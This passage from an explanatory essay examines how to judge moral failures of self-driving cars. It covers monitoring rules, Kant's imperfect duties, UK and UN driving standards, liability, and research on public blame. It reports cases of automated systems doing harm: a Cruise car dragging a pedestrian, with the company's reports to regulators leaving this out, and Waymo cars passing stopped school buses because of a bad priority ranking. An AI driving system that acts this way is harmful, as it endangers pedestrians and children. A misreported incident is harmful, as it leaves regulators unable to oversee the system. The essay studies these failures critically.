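- **Bounded:** whenever a chosen condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

A regulator could assess a car's trip in the same ways, but regular checks do not help if they use a running total. The table shows the share of the distance driven so far on which the car put the environment first.

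| Distance driven | Gentle driving first | Fast driving first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 100% | 0% |
| 50 km | 100% | 2% |
| 60 km | 85% | 18% |
| 80 km | 64% | 39% |
| 100 km | 51% | 51% |

If a car drives gently at first, it passes every check, because its early record makes up for its later neglect. Checking each 10-kilometre stretch separately would reveal the neglect whether it came early or late. Checking the car's driving separately in each town would be better still, because most people live in towns.

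Another option is to give the past less weight. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) describes existing methods as either ignoring the past or counting all of it, and counting all of it can take too much computation. If each kilometre counts 10% less than the one after it, the car that drives gently first finishes with a score of 0.6%, while the car that drives fast first finishes above 99%. Discounting therefore mainly excuses neglect that happened long ago.

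Some conflicts can only be resolved fairly over time. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests learning from practices such as taking turns and queuing. This works well when the same people gain and lose. For example, a passenger who arrives five minutes late today could have priority tomorrow. But if the car frightens a cyclist on Monday, that cyclist gains nothing when the car treats a different cyclist well on Tuesday.

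### When a pattern can be judged

Ideally, a car or regulator would notice neglect while there is still time to stop it. Runtime verification checks a system as it runs. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors that give one of three verdicts: true, false, or "?" if the events so far are not enough to decide.

Computer scientists call a "never" rule, such as never passing within one metre of a cyclist, a safety property. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines this as a property for which every violation becomes certain after a finite number of events. A monitor can report the first close pass immediately, but it cannot confirm that the car will never make one, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) explains, because the next pass might be too close. If a rule instead requires that something good eventually happen, a monitor can confirm that the rule has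 been met but can never find it broken while the system keeps running.

Under the rule that the car must drive gently for more than half the distance, the verdict on a trip certain to be 100 kilometres long stays open for at least the first 50. If the car alternates between gentle and fast kilometres, the verdict stays open until the end. If the car drives gently first, the monitor reports "true" just after 50 kilometres, and how the car drives afterwards cannot change that. If the passenger may change the destination, a long enough detour could reverse any result, so the monitor has to wait until the trip ends. For a fleet that keeps driving indefinitely, no finite record can show whether the rule is met. This fits Rakow and colleagues' cautious statement that such patterns allow monitoring "in some cases".

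*Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) studies rules of this kind, using a logic in which a condition can be required to hold for a minimum share of the time until some event. It proves that no program can decide, for every formula in this logic, whether any sequence of events could satisfy it. Counting kilometres after a trip is easy, but designers who write many such rules cannot rely on a general method for checking whether the rules are compatible.

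A practical solution is to turn the pattern into a "never" rule over short stretches. For example, the car may never put the environment second for more than 5 of any 10 consecutive kilometres. If the car drives gently for 51 kilometres and then hurries, a monitor would report the violation at about kilometre 56, before the car reaches most of the towns. But this rule gives the car less freedom to make up later for a bad stretch, and the car may break it on a long mountain road where it has no good alternative.

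### Kant's imperfect duties

Kant defined a perfect duty as one that "allows no exception in the interest of inclination". Imperfect duties, such as helping others, seem to allow exceptions. W. D. Ross asked what sort of duty this could be, if people are free to do it or not as they feel inclined. According to *About the Groundwork*, imperfect duties require people to work towards certain ends, namely other people's happiness and their own improvement, but not to do everything they can for these ends. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, also describe them as primarily duties to have certain ends.

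A goal pattern allows the same latitude but leaves out the end. Someone who helped on 51 of 100 occasions, and refused on the 49 when people needed help most, would have met a quota without caring much about others' happiness. A car may be unable to have ends of its own, but engineers can check whether its behaviour serves the end its designers intended. For each stretch where the car neglected the environment, they can compare what it gained with what others lost. A car that hurries past a hundred houses to save five seconds uses its latitude badly, regardless of how often it considers the environment overall.

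Kant's readers disagree about what justifies an exception to an imperfect duty. According to Wilson (2017), Thomas Hill thinks people may sometimes pass up a chance to help simply because they would rather do something else. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* also argues that imperfect duties allow such exceptions, while Pauline Kleingeld gives less weight to the passage that suggests this. On a stricter reading, only another moral demand can justify an exception. A car that followed Hill's reading could sometimes hurry because its passenger wanted to get home, but on the stricter reading it would need a moral reason, such as taking someone to hospital.

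The comparison also suggests that goal patterns do not suit every duty. Baron and Fahmy note that nobody has a right to enforce Kant's duties of love, which include helping others. This fits small courtesies, such as slowing down to let another driver merge, but it does not fit a cyclist's claim not to be knocked down. If a car knocks down one cyclist in a hundred, the 99 safe passes do not excuse the collision.

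### Where the tests disagree

The table shows which of the four cases count as moral failures under each test. The blame figures use the probabilities the makers should have assigned. For the ambulance, they assume that staying on the road raised the chance of lasting damage from 10% to 30%, and that mounting the pavement counted as a harm of 5 out of 100. The results for neglect over time assume that the car must meet each goal at least 95% of the times it applies.

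| Case | Broke specification | Caused harm | Blameworthy choice | Gave no weight | Neglect over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening pass | No | Yes, if the default is a calm ride | Yes (0.475) | Yes | No overall, yes on walled roads |
| Dog | No | Yes | Barely (0.04) | No | No |
| Missed pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Barely (under 0.0001) | No | No |
| Ambulance | No | Yes | Yes (0.19) | No overall, yes when the rules conflict | No overall, yes when the rules conflict |

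The designers did not foresee the problem in **the frightening pass**, so the car meets its specification and gives the cyclist's fear no weight. The overall count does not reveal the problem because only 4% of passes happen on walled roads. The verdict on harm depends on whether cyclists are entitled to feel safe as well as to be safe, a moral question that the definition does not answer.

The case of **the dog** shows that causing harm isn't always wrong. Strictly speaking, the car harmed the dog, which would probably have lived if the car had swerved. But swerving would have endangered people, and the designers had good reason to put them first. If every harm counted as a moral failure, the car would have failed by making the better choice. The owner may still be owed an apology or compensation, because a justified choice can leave duties to those it harms.

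**The missed pedestrian** is the only case that violates the specification, and the blame test barely detects it. The car gives pedestrians great weight but did not detect this one. Its log can't reveal a pattern, because it doesn't record other pedestrians whom the sensors missed and the car narrowly avoided by luck. If the sensors regularly miss people in dark clothes at night, those people have no influence on what the car does, and the weight test should count that as a failure. To find out whether this happens, engineers need to test the car with people whose positions they already know. They also need a standard for what the car should have detected, such as what a careful human driver would have seen.

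In the ambulance case, the car worked as specified and still did the wrong thing. It passes the specification test because the ranking it followed is part of the specification. It also satisfies the 95% rule because it made way for 97% of emergency vehicles, but it blocked both of the vehicles that needed it to move onto the pavement. The harm and blame tests detect the problem because they compare what the car did with what it could have done. The designers have to change the ranking, since repairing or retraining the car to follow it more accurately would not help the next patient.

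## How regulators and the public judge real driving decisions

The formal tests for moral failure do not specify what people can reasonably expect of a self-driving car. Regulators have borrowed a standard from the law on human drivers and say the car should drive at least as well as a careful and competent person.

### The careful and competent driver

In British law, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard. The test concerns the driving, not the driver's intentions, so it also works for a machine without intentions.

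The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this standard to self-driving vehicles. The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

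A careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought this standard was too low for a machine. The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one, and because it expected extra requirements to delay vehicles that would make the roads safer.

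It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because small fleets produce too little data. Britain has about 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so even a fleet that killed nobody would have to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour. Vehicles should, for example, follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and be considerate around people at greater risk, such as cyclists and children. The draft does not rank the principles, so a car behind a cyclist on a road with a solid line could still face a conflict between obeying the marking and crossing it to relieve the cyclist's stress.

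The call for evidence produced no clear definition of a careful and competent driver. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which the driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

### The driver model in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, has a model of a competent and careful driver that a computer can run. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver goes through three stages:

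- **Perception:** The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk once the other vehicle has moved 0.375 metres sideways from its usual position.
- **Decision:** The driver starts braking 0.75 seconds later.
- **Reaction:** The braking reaches its full strength, 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, after another 0.6 seconds.

The driver in the model needs about 42 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If that driver would have avoided a collision, the automated system has to avoid it too. This standard is clear, but it covers only collisions in a few motorway situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or braking suddenly, and cannot show whether a manoeuvre frightened anyone.

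A broader rule, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems in general. A UN forum adopted it in June 2026 with support from major markets including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States (UN News, 2026). It was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

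According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not rely on software that modifies itself by learning while it drives. The second requirement rules out the kind of machine that most worried Matthias, one that changes its own rules during use.

The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* explain that Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, a documented safety argument, and monitoring on the road. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to apply the human standard as long as they explain their choice. One company might compare its car with data on real drivers, and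 another might use a list of good behaviours. This flexibility suits a new technology, but it lets manufacturers help define the standard their own cars must meet.

### What the comparison settles and what it leaves out

Judged against a good driver, a car should at least have detected whatever a careful person would have seen. But if the car's laser scanner can detect someone no human could see, this standard gives the manufacturer no reason to use that ability.

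A self-driving car can have a good overall safety record and still occasionally make a mistake that a learner would know to avoid. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Regulators would excuse such a mistake if they judged the car's total record rather than each manoeuvre. The British draft leans towards judging behaviour, but the Act also requires ministers to monitor results.

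Discourtesy that breaks no rule is harder to cover. The word "considerate" in the British draft applies when a car legally passes a cyclist beside a wall but frightens them, although the draft gives no way to measure consideration. The measures under discussion at the UN mostly concern danger. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes European Commission research on early warning signs, using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, ranking a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. A car can frighten a cyclist without nearly crashing, so such an indicator could miss the problem.

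Investigators may also struggle to find out why a car did what it did. In October 2026, Japan warned a UN working group that this is especially difficult with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such systems make it harder to reproduce an accident and find its cause. The British draft leaves explainability to other regulations.

### A pedestrian dragged in San Francisco

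On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The failure was partly one of perception, because the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that the woman was under the car. The specification was also at fault. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the road, but the specification should have required the car to check first that nobody was trapped. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate concluded that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

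The company's conduct is easier to judge morally. Cruise's early reports to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company's 2024 penalties were for its reporting, not for how the car drove. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

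### Waymo cars and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while it is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them while their stop arms were still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

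This failure came from the software's priorities, and a change in prediction exposed it. The software could already rank getting out of the way above staying still, but this did no visible harm until the new predictions made the two conflict. Because a bad ranking can go unnoticed for a long time, engineers need to rerun their conflict scenarios after every update, including updates that don't change the ranking. Waymo responded by preventing the software from ranking the need to get out of the way above the duty to wait.

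Waymo's recall over illegal school bus passing covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and finished installing the new software on 17 November. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. In one, a car passed a school bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, saying it believed the new software made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

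The violations continued with the incident involving the remote worker's wrong answer in January 2026 and a further case on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. It said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported finishing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is weak evidence that the remedy worked, because the first event Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation either.

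Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The NTSB found that five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these counts do not show who is worse per mile. But even if Waymo's cars pass buses less often than the average driver, they fell short of the standard of a careful driver, who stays stopped for a bus until the children are safe.

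Waymo's decision to keep operating is a separate moral question. In late November, the company had reason to think the new software worked but had little experience with it. Pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have removed most of the remaining risk to children. The refusal to pause is hard to defend, even though nobody was hurt, because the inconvenience to passengers and the lost revenue would have been small.

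### A child and a cat

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between two stationary vehicles. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25. It braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. Investigators have not yet determined the cause.

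Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its computer model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This suggests that the car reacted well, but the model assumes that the human driver had the same initial speed. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school. The collision happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

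The driver model in Regulation 157, though designed for motorways, shows how much speed matters. The model driver needs almost 15 metres to stop from 17 mph, but less than 8 metres from 10 mph. If a child appears 10 metres ahead, the faster driver hits her at nearly full speed, while the slower one stops in time. Investigators therefore have to ask how the car should have approached the queue, as well as how quickly it braked.

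In October 2025, a Waymo car pulling away from the kerb in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. The case raises a question about whose safety counts. The company said the cat had darted under the car. Security footage later showed a woman crouching beside the car and trying to coax the cat out. A human driver could not have seen the cat under the car either, but might have waited because of the woman's behaviour.

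Whether this counts as a failure depends partly on the specification. In May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN rules' definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a car may encounter, but a rule can treat an animal as an obstacle without giving its life any value of its own.

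### Who should pay

Victims need compensation even when nobody deserves blame. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) compares several ways to provide it. The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold liable because it designed the car, but heavy liability could prevent companies from developing cars that save lives, while complete protection from liability would remove an incentive to make them safer.

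The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to the claim that self-driving cars save lives. If they cut annual road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. That looks like sacrificing some people for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that each person's risk beforehand is what matters. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but wearing one is still in everyone's interest.

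Their reply works only if no identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. If cars became safer for passengers but more dangerous for cyclists, the objection would apply again. The British draft addresses this problem but rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, so it might permit a small increase for cyclists in return for a large benefit to passengers.

A different problem with making users liable for failing to intervene is that few people could stay alert for such rare accidents. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. A person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year in an equally safe automated car would have one about every 97 years on average. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that publicly blaming users for a death they had no real chance to prevent would be a form of defamation, because the accusation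 would be false.

They prefer that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who uses such a car imposes a similar risk on others and only luck determines whose car hits someone. British law already separates payment from blame to some extent. The insurer compensates the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself.

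### How people blame machines and humans

Researchers who study blame usually describe the same event to different groups of people, changing only whether a human or a machine was in control. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, ran three experiments about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still held its manufacturer more liable than they held a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The researchers argue that people pay more attention to an automated car, so they more readily imagine what it could have done differently.

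A death in Dallas in August 2026 shows how this could happen. Police said a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. The CBS News headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), describes the sequence accurately but names the Waymo and not the make of the car that hit him first.

Earlier studies had similar findings for fully automated cars. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reported two studies in which people considered how difficult a situation was but still blamed automated cars more than human drivers. In five experiments with 1,267 participants, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) found that people considered a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car, even when the injuries were the same and someone else had caused it.

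The pattern can reverse when a person and a machine share control. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, found that when only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the driver. This supports Elish's concern that people may blame the nearest human for an automated system's failures.

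People may also expect different choices from machines than from humans. Malle and colleagues (2015) asked 316 participants about a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the sacrifice. People might therefore blame a car for following the German ethics code's ban on offsetting victims.

These experiments used written descriptions of events, and most took place before many people had ridden in a driverless car. They are good evidence that the type of driver affects blame, but weaker evidence of how a jury would decide a real case after hearing from engineers and victims.

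### Whether blame is evidence of moral failure

If people blame a machine more than a human for the same act, they may have good reason. A car with laser scanners can detect things that a human cannot, its makers had years to consider a choice that a driver makes in half a second, and a fault in its software may affect thousands of other cars. These are reasons to expect more of the manufacturer, but the extra attention a driverless car attracts is not.

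Investigators can therefore treat public blame as a reason to check the facts more closely. In the Cruise case, blaming the company because its car hit a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path is a weak complaint unless the car could have avoided her. The complaint that the car drove on with her underneath is much stronger, because stopping to check was possible and obviously right.

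A lack of public blame proves even less. Thousands of human drivers passed Austin's school buses, each endangering children in the same way Waymo did, but they received far less national attention. People also cannot blame a car for a pattern they have not noticed, such as frightening cyclists only on roads with walls.

Public expectations should help set the standard. The British government held six workshops on what "careful and competent" should mean, and participants described good driving more by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, than by accident statistics. These descriptions can help decide what a cyclist is entitled to count on, which is the default that the formal definition of harm requires. But people's expectations also reflect how others have treated them. Cyclists who are used to close passes may expect nothing better, and a car that only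 met their expectations would still treat them badly.
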